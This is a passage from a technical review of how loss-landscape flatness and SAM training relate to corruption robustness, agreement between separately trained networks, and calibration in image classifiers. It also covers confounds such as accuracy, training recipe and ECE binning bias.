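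The ResNets' correlations between flatness and error were also similar on corrupted and clean images, differing by at most 0.16 for the same measure and radius. One would expect this if clean accuracy largely determined which of these networks did well on corrupted images.

### Clean accuracy as a rival predictor

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how well clean accuracy alone predicts accuracy on changed images. Their models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern convolutional networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the original test set against its accuracy on the changed one, using a probit scale. This scale stretches the ends of the range, so the step from 98% to 99% is larger than the step from 50% to 51%.

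For many changes, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. $R^2$, the share of variation in accuracy on the changed images that the line accounts for, was 0.990 for fog in CIFAR-10-C across 790 models and 0.940 for brightness across 519. For fog, varying the regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line without changing it. Many of these choices also change sharpness. So if flatter networks do better in fog, it is probably because they are more accurate in general.

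An $R^2$ of 0.990 still leaves some room for other causes. The typical distance from the line is a tenth of the total spread, which is large in a collection that includes both very weak and very strong models. A difference of a few points between two good networks could go unnoticed in such a plot.

The line fits much less well for Gaussian noise, one of the worst cases in CIFAR-10-C. $R^2$ was only 0.44, so the typical distance from the line was three quarters of the total spread. Miller and colleagues found the relationship closer to linear on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C for every corruption they compared.

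A simple model explains both the line and this exception. Suppose the images of two classes are normally distributed around $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation $s$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{s\,\|\theta\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the probit scale is its inverse. If a corruption multiplies the class means by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, it multiplies every classifier's probit accuracy by $\alpha/\gamma$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=2$, an accuracy of 99% falls to 88% and one of 90% falls to 74%. All classifiers lie on one line, and their order stays the same. Moving the means in a random direction as well makes little difference when images have many pixels.

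Noise breaks this pattern if the original images vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose a classifier can use either of two features. A coarse feature averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and a fine feature has means and a standard deviation ten times smaller. A classifier that uses either feature alone is 84% accurate on clean images. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features lowers the accuracy of the coarse-feature classifier to 81% and that of the fine-feature classifier to 58%. If the noise in each feature instead has half that feature's standard deviation, both classifiers fall to 81%. Consistent with this example, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues replaced ordinary Gaussian noise with noise that varied in the same directions as the CIFAR-10 images.

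Another predictor would therefore be most useful for noise, but the same example shows that flatness can fail there too. To produce logits of the same size, the fine-feature classifier needs a weight ten times as large. The curvature of its loss depends on the square of the feature, so it is 100 times lower than that of the coarse-feature classifier. This means the classifier that fails under noise is much flatter. Adaptive measures multiply the curvature by the squared weight, which makes the two classifiers equally sharp, so they don't predict the failure either. Image changes are still equivalent to weight changes, but at a typical feature value, noise of 0.5 corresponds to a weight change of 0.5 for the coarse-feature classifier and 50 for the fine-feature one, which is far beyond the range that ordinary sharpness measures cover.

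### SAM beyond the accuracy line

SAM improves robustness most in networks without convolutions. In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) trained networks on ImageNet with only basic image processing. Besides vision transformers, they tested MLP-Mixers, which combine information from different image patches through fully connected layers. They averaged corruption accuracy over 19 corruption types instead of the usual 15.

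| Network | Clean accuracy, without → with SAM | ImageNet-C, without → with SAM | Largest Hessian eigenvalue, without → with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.5% → 79.3% | 50.0% → 52.2% | 179.8 → 42.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6% → 79.9% | 46.6% → 56.5% | 738.8 → 20.9 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 66.4% → 77.4% | 33.8% → 48.8% | 1644.4 → 22.5 |

All three networks became flatter, and each gained more accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones. A change in confidence probably didn't cause the flattening, because SAM raised the transformer's training loss from 0.65 to 0.82, and lower confidence usually increases curvature in a well-fitted network. The norm of the transformer's weights also grew by about 31%. In layers where normalisation cancels the size of the weights, uniform growth of that amount would reduce curvature only about 1.7-fold, far less than the 35-fold fall.

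The transformers also allow a rough test of whether higher clean accuracy explains the gain in robustness. Chen and colleagues give results for six transformers of different sizes, each trained with and without SAM. Among the six trained without SAM, corruption accuracy rises by about half a point for each point of clean accuracy. A straight line through these six predicts 49.5% on ImageNet-C at the clean accuracy of the SAM-trained ViT-B/16, which reached 56.5%. All six SAM-trained transformers lie above the line, by 1.7 to 7 points. ViT-B/32 with SAM was also less accurate on clean images than ViT-S/8 without it (73.6% against 76.0%), but more accurate on corrupted ones (50.7% against 47.1%).

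So SAM does more for these transformers than raise their clean accuracy. The effect is smaller elsewhere. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' main ResNet-18 results, SAM raised clean and corruption accuracy about equally. It helped Tan and colleagues' ResNet-50 much less under blur than under impulse noise.

The fall in curvature may not explain the transformers' robustness. Chen and colleagues found that strong augmentation raised the clean accuracy of ViT-B/16 to 79.6%, almost as high as SAM did. It also more than doubled the network's largest eigenvalue to 1,659, which was 79 times that of the SAM network. But when they added random noise to the weights, the augmented network's training loss rose by only 0.38, compared with 6.01 for the ordinary network and 0.14 for the SAM network. Strong augmentation made the network sharper in its steepest direction but flatter on average. This comparison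 concerns clean accuracy, so it doesn't show which kind of flatness, if either, matters for corrupted images.

### Augmentation that resembles the corruption

The most direct way to prepare a network for a corruption is to train it on images with that corruption. In the two-feature example, a linear classifier that uses both features reaches at most 92% accuracy on clean images, which it does by giving the fine feature ten times the weight of the coarse one. Adding noise of 0.5 to both features lowers its accuracy to 65%. Training on noisy examples cuts the fine feature's weight to about half that of the coarse one, which raises accuracy on noisy images to 82% but lowers accuracy on clean images to 85%.

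Trinh and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they applied one corruption at a time to half the training images. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a given corruption made the network more robust to that corruption but could reduce its accuracy on clean images and under other corruptions. Zoom blur was the best corruption to train on and gave better results than DAMP on average across all the corruptions, but it lowered accuracy on clean images and on those with changed brightness. DAMP improved accuracy under every corruption without reducing accuracy on clean images.

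A network can do well on ImageNet-C because its augmented training images resemble the corrupted test images, whatever the sharpness of its minimum. Several augmentation methods improve robustness to the test corruptions without using them in training. According to Trinh and colleagues, Mintun and colleagues (2021) attributed this to that resemblance, and built ImageNet-C-bar from corruptions that remain difficult for networks trained with these methods. If augmentation also makes the network sharper, as it often does, a comparison across training recipes will show sharper networks doing better on corrupted images even if sharpness itself has no effect.

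### Worst-case changes to an image

Training for flatness gives much less protection against adversarial attacks, which target the weaknesses of a particular network. Trinh and colleagues attacked their ResNet-50 networks by changing each pixel slightly, in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss. The error rate rose from about 23% to 90.7% with dropout and 90.4% with SAM. DAMP did best, with an error rate of 88.3%.

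Walter and colleagues proved in a 2026 ICLR paper that flatness gives local but not global adversarial robustness. With two-class cross-entropy, for example, an attack that drives the margin from 10 to −10 starts and ends where the loss has very little curvature. The confidence factor in the curvature, $p(1-p)$, is 0.000045 at both ends but reaches 0.25 where the margin is zero. Low curvature at the original image gives no information about how near that high-curvature region is.

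## Flatness and agreement between separately trained networks

Separately trained networks usually end up in different regions of weight space, so the steepness of the loss around one need not be related to where another ends up or what it predicts. Even two networks in the same flat region can make different predictions for the same input.

### Disagreement along a flat line

Suppose every image has two features, shape and background, and in the training images both equal 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A network predicts "cat" if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is positive. On the training images the margin is always $w_1+w_2$, so a network with weights $(4, 0)$, which looks only at shape, has the same loss as one with weights $(0, 4)$, which looks only at background. Both also have the same Hessian,

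$$H=p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $p(1-p)$ is 0.018 at a margin of 4. The loss is the same everywhere on the straight line between them.

The two networks disagree on 15% of new images if the background is misleading in 15% of them, and on none if it is never misleading. The training loss and its curvature are the same in both cases because they depend only on the training images.

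### What differs between two runs

A disagreement figure means little without knowing what changed from one run to the next. The two networks may start from different weights, see the same images in a different order, learn from different images, or follow different recipes. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, separated the first three. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaged over 100 networks in each setting:

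| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Two networks with the same starting weights disagreed on 30% of the test set when only the order of the images changed. Using entirely separate training images added only about 5 percentage points. The matched-seed figures of Mason-Williams and colleagues compare networks with the same recipe and training images but different seeds, so they measure the combined effect of initial weights and image order.

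Engineers often call disagreement between an old model and its replacement "churn". *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) measures the churn that comes from resampling the training data. On nine chemistry benchmarks, 8.0 to 21.8% of predictions changed between two retrainings, while accuracy changed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The benchmarks use molecules, but image classifiers can also change many predictions with little change in accuracy, since a retrained network's new mistakes can offset the ones it no longer makes.

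### How accuracy limits disagreement

Two networks can predict different classes for an image only if at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$. It also can't be smaller than the difference between them:

$$|e_1-e_2|\;\le\;\text{disagreement}\;\le\;e_1+e_2.$$

Two networks that are each 90% accurate can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20% of images. If their errors are independent and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the nine other classes, both are right on 81% of images and both are wrong on 1%. They choose the same wrong class on a ninth of that 1%, or 0.11% of images. They therefore agree on 81.11% and disagree on 18.89%, which is close to the maximum.

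Real networks' errors overlap much more than they would by chance. In the table above, two networks disagree about as often as a single network is wrong. If two 90% accurate networks disagree on 10% of images, both must be wrong on at least 5% of all images. So when one network is wrong, the other is also wrong at least half the time, compared with a tenth of the time if their errors were independent.

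More accurate networks can disagree on fewer inputs, so a correlation between flatness and agreement may only reflect accuracy. A simple correction is to divide disagreement by the error rate. For Mason-Williams and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 1.01 for the main baseline, 0.83 for the flattest baseline, and 0.75 for augmentation with SAM, which was far sharper than either baseline. The flatter and the sharper networks therefore both agreed more than the main baseline, even after correcting for accuracy.

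### When disagreement equals test error

Nakkiran and Bansal observed in 2020 that networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as each of them errs. Jiang and colleagues found that this nearly holds for networks trained on the same data too. They tested several designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, varying settings such as width, depth and batch size. When the networks shared training images, test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Disagreement could therefore be used to estimate test error without labels.

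Jiang and colleagues also proved that the two must be equal if an ensemble of the trained networks is calibrated. The ensemble consists of a great many training runs of the same design, each with one vote, so the probability it gives class $k$ for an image $x$ is the share of runs that predict $k$, written $h_k(x)$. It is calibrated if, for every class $k$ and every share $q$, a fraction $q$ of the images with $h_k(x) = q$ really belongs to class $k$. This must hold for all classes, not just the class with the most votes.

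Suppose that for some images, 60% of the runs predict "cat" and 40% predict "dog". Two randomly chosen runs disagree on such an image with probability $0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6=0.48$. If the ensemble is calibrated, 60% of these images are cats, which 40% of the runs get wrong, and 40% are dogs, which 60% of the runs get wrong. The average error is therefore $0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6$, also 0.48. The true label behaves like the prediction of one more run, so a run disagrees with the label as often as with another run.

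The proof by Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, makes this clearer. If $Y$ is the true class of a random image $X$, then

$$\text{expected test error}=1-\mathbb{E}\bigl[h_Y(X)\bigr],\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=1-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k h_k(X)^2\Bigr].$$

The second expression is the error expected if the ensemble's vote shares are the true class probabilities. Calibration makes this equal to the actual error. The argument is not specific to neural networks. It also applies to a single network with calibrated softmax probabilities if its predictions are sampled from them.

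When calibration is imperfect, the gap between disagreement and test error is at most the class-aggregated calibration error,

$$\int_0^1\Bigl|\sum_k P\bigl(Y=k,\;h_k(X)=q\bigr)-q\sum_k P\bigl(h_k(X)=q\bigr)\Bigr|\,dq.$$

This measure pools all classes and compares each vote share $q$ with how often classes with that share are correct. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the bound was about 0.10 when the runs shared their training images and about 0.05 when they didn't. The actual gaps were about 0.03 and 0.01, so the bound was three to four times too large, but it was larger where the gap was larger.

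The theorem relates agreement to accuracy and calibration and does not involve weights or curvature. If a recipe makes networks more accurate and their votes remain calibrated, the networks will agree more, whether their minima are flat or sharp. Calibration of the votes also differs from the calibration that SAM experiments usually measure. Temperature scaling, for example, changes a network's ECE and sharpness but none of its votes, so every run can be badly overconfident while the ensemble of votes is calibrated.

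### Kirsch and Gal's criticism

Kirsch and Gal point out that a low ECE isn't enough to make disagreement equal error. In the cat and dog example, suppose 60% of the images are still cats but the rest are trucks. The top class gets 60% of the votes and is right 60% of the time, so the ECE is zero. Two runs still disagree 48% of the time, but the error is now $0.6\times0.4+0.4\times1=0.64$, because no run predicts "truck".

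Their main objection is that the method is circular. It is meant to estimate test error without labels, but its guarantee depends on calibration on the new images, which can't be checked without labels. Anyone with those labels can measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but suggest that calibration may be safe to assume on new images from the same source as the training data.

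Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They started with the test images on which the networks agreed most and gradually added those with more disagreement. Calibration worsened as they added these images, even on CIFAR-10, and was much worse on CINIC-10, which also includes shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The bound is therefore weakest on images where the networks disagree, which is where an estimate of the error would be most useful.

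The observed relationship between disagreement and test error held up better than the theory behind it. As disagreement grew, test error rose almost linearly and the gap between the two levelled off. Jiang and colleagues had similarly mixed results on a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to test error for most combinations of training and test style, but not for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Disagreement is often a useful estimate of test error, but nobody can tell from unlabelled images alone when it will fail.

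### Flat minima with similar and dissimilar networks

In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) tested more broadly whether flatness and similarity go together. They trained thousands of networks, mostly ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10, with different batch sizes and five runs per setting. They measured the largest eigenvalue and trace of each network's Hessian, and two properties of pairs of networks.

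Mode connectivity measures whether low training error persists between two minima. The researchers searched for a curved path through weight space from one trained network to the other and recorded the training error along it. Two networks are well connected if the error stays near zero along the path, and poorly connected if every path the researchers find crosses a barrier of high error. CKA similarity compares which images each network treats alike, based on the networks' output probabilities. It is 1 for identical outputs and near 0 for very different ones. The researchers computed it on blends of two training images because well-fitted networks nearly always agree on the training images themselves.

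All the flat networks had low training loss, but they fell into three groups:

- poorly connected networks, mostly narrow ones
- well-connected networks with dissimilar outputs
- well-connected networks with similar outputs, which had the highest test accuracy

The first two groups had almost the same Hessian eigenvalues but different test accuracy. The second group resembles the shape and background networks, which can disagree on new images even though a path of constant training loss connects them. Yang and colleagues never found the opposite case, in which networks are similar but not well connected.

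Adding training data made the minima sharper, as measured by the Hessian, but made the networks more similar. Replacing some labels with wrong ones made the networks less similar and less well connected but hardly changed the Hessian. Curvature alone would not have predicted either change in similarity.

The boundary between sharp and flat networks coincided with a more than tenfold fall in training loss, so it may be due to the networks' growing confidence. CKA similarity also differs from prediction agreement, since two networks can choose the same class with different probabilities. The study still shows that flat networks can have either high or low similarity.

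### The trade-off between sharpness and diversity

Researchers have found flatness and agreement rising together mainly in ensembles, where agreement is a drawback. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff*, trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. All members of an ensemble used the same SAM radius, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.3 across the CIFAR-10 ensembles. The researchers measured adaptive worst-case sharpness on training images. Their main measure of diversity was disagreement divided by the average error rate, both computed on corrupted images.

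Flatter ensembles were less diverse on all three datasets. Their members were more accurate on corrupted images, but combining them removed a smaller share of the errors. Since the diversity measure divides by the error rate, higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the lower diversity. The pattern also appeared with two other measures of diversity and two other measures of sharpness, and it was stronger in narrower networks and in those with many weights removed.

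The cost to the ensembles was limited. Averaged over the five severity levels, their accuracies on corrupted images were:

| Training of the three members | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.8% | 50.7% | 29.6% |
| SAM | 76.3% | 51.3% | 30.8% |
| SharpBalance | 77.3% | 52.5% | 32.1% |

The SAM ensembles still beat the ordinary ones on every dataset, because their better members made up for the lost diversity. But at the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C, the advantage was only 0.14 points. SharpBalance, the method Lu and colleagues propose, recovers some of the diversity by training each member with SAM on the images that have the largest loss gradients in the other two networks, and with ordinary training on the rest. An ensemble whose three members used different SAM radii reached only 76.3% on CIFAR-10-C, no better than one with a single radius.

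In the experiments, a larger SAM radius lowered both sharpness and diversity, but this does not show that lower sharpness causes the loss of diversity. In the main matched-seed results, SAM also cut the ratio of disagreement to error from 1.01 to 0.82, even though it made ResNet-18 sharper. SAM may therefore make networks' mistakes more alike whether or not it flattens the minimum.

Lu and colleagues support the trade-off with a theorem, but only for a much simpler case, a quadratic loss. Its curvature doesn't depend on the weights' values, so SAM can't change it. For a weight with curvature $a$, each step multiplies the distance between two runs by $1-\eta a$ under gradient descent and by $1-\eta a-\eta\rho a^2$ under a simplified SAM. With $a=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.5$, ten steps leave 35% of the original distance under gradient descent and 20% under the simplified SAM.

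In the theorem, sharpness is the rise in loss within a fixed radius of the average weights at that point in training. This includes the remaining slope, which shrinks as training approaches the minimum. SAM lowers both sharpness and diversity because it converges faster, and about fifteen steps of ordinary gradient descent would have almost the same effect. With enough training examples, the model has only one minimum, so all runs end at the same weights if they train for long enough. The theorem therefore doesn't cover real networks that settle in different regions.

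### Reproducible predictions or a better ensemble

Disagreement between the old and new networks is mostly a drawback for a company that periodically replaces a single network. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that changed predictions can disrupt systems built around the old model without improving accuracy. It also describes the fairness concern that a decision about a person may seem arbitrary if equally accurate models treat that person differently.

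An ensemble can be more accurate than its members only if they sometimes disagree. Suppose three networks are each 90% accurate and the ensemble takes a majority vote. If they make the same mistakes, the ensemble is also 90% accurate. If no two err on the same image, each pair disagrees on 20% of images and the ensemble is always right.

Between these extremes, the amount of disagreement doesn't determine how much ensembling improves accuracy. Suppose all three networks make the same mistake on 5% of images, and each is also wrong on another 5% that the other two get right. Each network is 90% accurate, each pair disagrees on 10% of images, and the ensemble is 95% accurate by majority vote. Now suppose instead that each pair makes the same mistake on a different 5% of images, which the third network gets right. Each network is still 90% accurate and each pair still disagrees on 10% of images,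 but the ensemble is only 85% accurate, which is worse than any of its members.

A large enough ensemble can also make predictions reproducible, even when its members often disagree. If 60% of training runs classify an image as a cat and 40% as a dog, two single networks disagree with probability 0.48. Two separately trained majority-vote ensembles disagree with probability 0.26 if each has 25 networks, and 0.04 if each has 101. This requires training and running every network in the ensemble.

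## Confounds that create or reverse the correlations

A confound is a third quantity that affects both sharpness and an outcome such as ECE. It can make sharpness and the outcome correlate when neither influences the other, or reverse the sign of their correlation.

### Six recipes on three datasets

The six ResNet-18 recipes of Mason-Williams and colleagues provide an example. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank among the $n$ recipes and computes

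$$r=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a recipe's two ranks. It is 1 if two quantities put the recipes in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The paper doesn't report the correlations below. They are new arithmetic on its printed averages, with the Fisher–Rao norm as the measure of sharpness:

| Dataset | Test accuracy | ECE | Corruption accuracy | Disagreement |
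|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.94 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.71 | −0.49 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| TinyImageNet | −0.20 | −0.83 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, ranking the six recipes from sharpest to flattest by Fisher–Rao norm also ranks them from lowest to highest ECE. But ranking them from most to least accurate gives the same order, so the norm adds nothing to the ranking that accuracy doesn't already provide. On CIFAR-100, accuracy ranks disagreement perfectly, while the norm's correlation with disagreement is only −0.71. On TinyImageNet, that correlation is positive, so the sharper recipes disagree more.

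Six averages are weak evidence because chance alone could produce strong correlations among them. Of their 720 possible orders, 98 (14%) give a correlation of at least 0.71 in one direction or the other, so chance could explain the figures for disagreement on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The perfect correlation with accuracy depends on the baseline's 72.0% being lower than weight decay's 72.1%, a gap smaller than the standard error of each figure (0.2 points). Two of the six recipes also share augmentation, so a single effect of augmentation moves a third of the data.

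### Test accuracy

Partial correlation estimates how two quantities would correlate if a third stayed fixed. For sharpness $S$, calibration error $E$ and accuracy $A$, it is

$$r_{SE\cdot A}=\frac{r_{SE}-r_{SA}\,r_{EA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SA}^2)(1-r_{EA}^2)}}.$$

The CIFAR-10 recipes rank in the same order by sharpness and by accuracy, so this calculation gives zero divided by zero, and the ranks contain no information about how sharpness relates to calibration at a fixed accuracy. Controlling for accuracy strengthens the correlation between sharpness and ECE from −0.49 to −0.92 on CIFAR-100 and from −0.83 to −0.96 on TinyImageNet. With six recipes and one control, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 in size to pass the usual 5% test. Both adjusted correlations pass, though the test is only approximate for so few ranks. On these two datasets, sharper recipes seem to be better calibrated at equal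 accuracy.

Adjusting for accuracy works fully only if accuracy is measured well. Suppose sharpness and ECE each have a correlation of −0.9 with a network's true accuracy and no other connection. They then correlate at 0.81, and their partial correlation controlling for true accuracy is zero. If measured accuracy has a correlation of only 0.9 with true accuracy, controlling for it leaves a partial correlation of 0.45, and sharpness seems to predict ECE beyond accuracy when it doesn't. Accuracy and ECE should also come from different test images, because an overconfident network that happens to get a few extra images wrong has both a lower accuracy and a higher ECE.

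Matching avoids the formula by comparing only networks that are equally accurate. The image experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues contain 11 pairs of recipes whose printed test accuracies differ by at most 0.1 points, with the same architecture, dataset, batch size and learning rate. Taking the network with the higher Fisher–Rao norm as the sharper one gives these counts:

| Outcome | Pairs in which the sharper network did better |
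|---|---|
| ECE | 10 of 11 |
| Corruption accuracy | 6 of 11 |
| Disagreement | 5 of 11 |

When accuracy is matched, sharpness predicts robustness and agreement about as well as chance, whether flatter or sharper networks are expected to do better. Sharpness still predicts ECE, but the training recipe predicts it slightly better. In ten of the pairs, only one network was trained with weight decay, and that network was always better calibrated. The flatter network had the lower ECE in only one pair, VGG19 on TinyImageNet, where weight decay lowered ECE from 0.303 to 0.265 without raising the norm.

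### Training loss and confidence

Weight decay probably improves calibration by lowering confidence, and lower confidence also raises curvature. One control is to stop every network at the same training loss, as Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) did at a cross-entropy of 0.01 in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. Mason-Williams and colleagues instead trained every network for 100 epochs, so their networks finished at different losses.

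Trained networks can be matched on training loss by dividing their logits by a temperature and then recomputing sharpness. The adjustment has to lower confidence. For example, the ResNet-18 trained with augmentation and SAM misclassifies 2.3% of its training images. A misclassified image's true class has a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 0.69. The network's average loss therefore can't fall below 0.016 at any temperature. The baseline's is about 0.0001, so the two can be matched only by making the baseline less confident.

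Controlling for confidence can also hide a real relationship between sharpness and calibration. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean test confidence minus its test accuracy, so holding both fixed leaves no variation in ECE for sharpness to explain. It is therefore better to control for confidence on the training images. On the test images, researchers can check whether sharpness predicts the ECE that remains after temperature scaling.

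If flatness changed confidence, and confidence then changed ECE, controlling for confidence would remove a real effect of flatness. But for measures based on the Hessian or the Fisher–Rao norm, part of the dependence is known to come from confidence affecting measured flatness, because rescaling the logits changes these measures without any further training.

Within a single training run, time is a confound as well. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* reports these correlations between ECE and Gauss–Newton sharpness over the course of training, averaged over four learning rates:

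| Images | Gradient descent | SGD | SAM | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Test | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

Sharpness tracks calibration on new images almost perfectly across the first three optimisers, but the link disappears with AdamW and Muon.

Sharpness and ECE can correlate simply because both rise during training, so one check is to correlate their changes between checkpoints as well as their levels. Suppose sharpness is 10, 21, 29 and 40 at four checkpoints and ECE is 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.07. The levels have a correlation of 0.96. But sharpness rises by 11, 8 and 11 while ECE rises by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01, so the changes have a correlation of −1.

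### Training recipe and architecture

In Simpson's paradox, a trend holds within every group but reverses when the groups are combined. The ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 show this for sharpness and accuracy. Each cell below gives the Fisher–Rao norm and the test accuracy at one batch size and learning rate, and the last column is the rank correlation within the row:

| Recipe | 256, 0.001 | 128, 0.001 | 256, 0.01 | 128, 0.01 | Correlation |
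|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.032, 72.0% | 0.013, 76.7% | 0.015, 83.8% | 0.003, 85.0% | −0.8 |
| SAM | 0.107, 79.4% | 0.072, 83.3% | 0.042, 85.5% | 0.024, 86.8% | −1 |
| Augmentation | 3.940, 88.6% | 2.465, 90.5% | 2.390, 92.1% | 2.086, 92.3% | −1 |
| Augmentation + SAM | 5.571, 90.8% | 4.070, 92.1% | 1.165, 93.1% | 1.012, 93.3% | −1 |

Within each row, flatter networks tend to be more accurate, but across all 16 cells the correlation between sharpness and accuracy is +0.64. This reversal occurs because augmentation greatly raises both sharpness and accuracy, and this difference between rows outweighs the trend within them. The relationship between sharpness and disagreement reverses in the same way. Flatter networks tend to agree more within each row, but the pooled correlation is −0.63.

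The correlation also depends on which recipes are included. The table leaves out the two recipes with weight decay, where the correlation between sharpness and accuracy is +0.8.

Architecture can cause the opposite reversal. Without regularisation, at a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001, VGG19 has a Fisher–Rao norm of 0.022 and an accuracy of 78.2%, ResNet-18 has 0.032 and 72.0%, and the vision transformer has 0.221 and 61.0%. The flatter architectures are more accurate here, but among the six recipes within each architecture, the sharper ones tend to be more accurate.

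Analysing each group separately prevents these reversals, but the trend within a group may not be causal. The learning rate and batch size change along each row of the table, and either could affect sharpness and accuracy independently. Isolating the effect of one setting requires comparing pairs of networks that differ only in that setting.

### Bins and sample size in ECE

ECE is biased upwards in small samples because it adds up absolute gaps. If a bin holds $n_m$ images and the network is right with probability $p$ on each, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_m}$. The average size of a normally distributed error is 0.8 standard deviations, so even a perfectly calibrated bin shows an average gap of about

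$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}}.$$

On a finite test set, even a perfectly calibrated network has an expected ECE above zero, and this bias is smaller when the network is more confident. With bins 0.05 wide, a perfectly calibrated network whose confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 has an expected ECE of 3.1% on 1,000 test images and 1.0% on 10,000. A perfectly calibrated network that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.97 has an expected ECE of 0.4% on 1,000 images. Higher confidence usually goes with lower curvature, so this bias alone can make flat networks look better calibrated.

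Wide bins cause the opposite error, underestimating miscalibration. Suppose half of a bin's predictions have a confidence of 0.7, half have 0.9, and 80% of each half are correct. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the gap between them is zero. Splitting the bin between the two confidence levels shows a gap of 0.1 in each half.

To control for errors in measured expected calibration error (ECE), one can use the same images for every network, repeat the calculation with several bin widths, and estimate the bias. The bias can be estimated by drawing random labels from the network's own predicted probabilities and computing ECE on them. The network is perfectly calibrated with respect to labels drawn this way, so its measured ECE is an estimate of the bias.

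*Too Sharp, Too Sure* also uses kernel calibration error, which compares predictions by how close their confidences are and needs no bins. This measure's correlations with sharpness were close to those of ECE, at 0.97 on test images for SGD and −0.16 for Muon, so binning doesn't explain the pattern there. In the main ResNet-18 results, calibration error was 18.6% for the baseline and 1.4% for augmentation with SAM. A bias of about a percentage point can't explain that difference, but it could easily explain the difference between 1.4% and the 1.3% that the same recipe reached with smaller batches.

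### Sharpness measured away from a minimum

A network can be far from a minimum of the loss on images or labels that differ from those used in training, as in the random-label experiment. A sharpness measure computed on such data may then mostly reflect the slope of the loss.

Measured sharpness can reflect the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. In the one-weight example, the network is at the lowest point of the sharp valley, $0.02+50(w-1)^2$, on the training images. If the valley has the same shape on other images but its lowest point is at 1.1, the loss on those images has a slope of −10 at $w=1$. Moving the weight by 0.00025, the distance in the average-case measure of Mason-Williams and colleagues, then changes the loss by about 0.0025 because of the slope and by 0.000003 because of the curvature. The measured sharpness is about 800 times higher than on the training images,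 though the curvature is 100 in both cases.

Moving the weights in both directions cancels the slope:

$$\tfrac12\bigl[L(\theta+\delta)+L(\theta-\delta)\bigr]-L(\theta).$$

In the example, this gives 0.000003 on both sets of images. No similar fix exists for the Fisher–Rao norm, because it already measures a slope.

The choice of images had a large effect on the sharpness measured for the VGG19 networks trained with augmentation. Their average-case sharpness was 0.197 on augmented images and 0.0096 on clean ones, a 20-fold difference. The Fisher–Rao norm was 34% lower on the clean images, and Relative Flatness was 30% lower. A fair comparison therefore measures every network on the same images with the same labels, and reports the size of the gradient on those images.

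### Testing a measure one setting at a time

Jiang and colleagues designed the best-known test of whether a measure predicts the generalisation gap without relying on a confound. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training): batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width.

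Their basic score is Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, the share of pairs that the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. A measure can score well on $\tau$ by tracking a single hyperparameter. A hypothetical measure that ranked networks by depth alone, and ordered networks of equal depth at random, would score 0.362.

They therefore also computed $\tau$ within small groups of networks that differed in only one hyperparameter. They averaged $\tau$ over all the groups for each hyperparameter, then averaged the results over the seven hyperparameters to get a score called $\Psi$. The measure based only on depth falls to 0.11 on this score.

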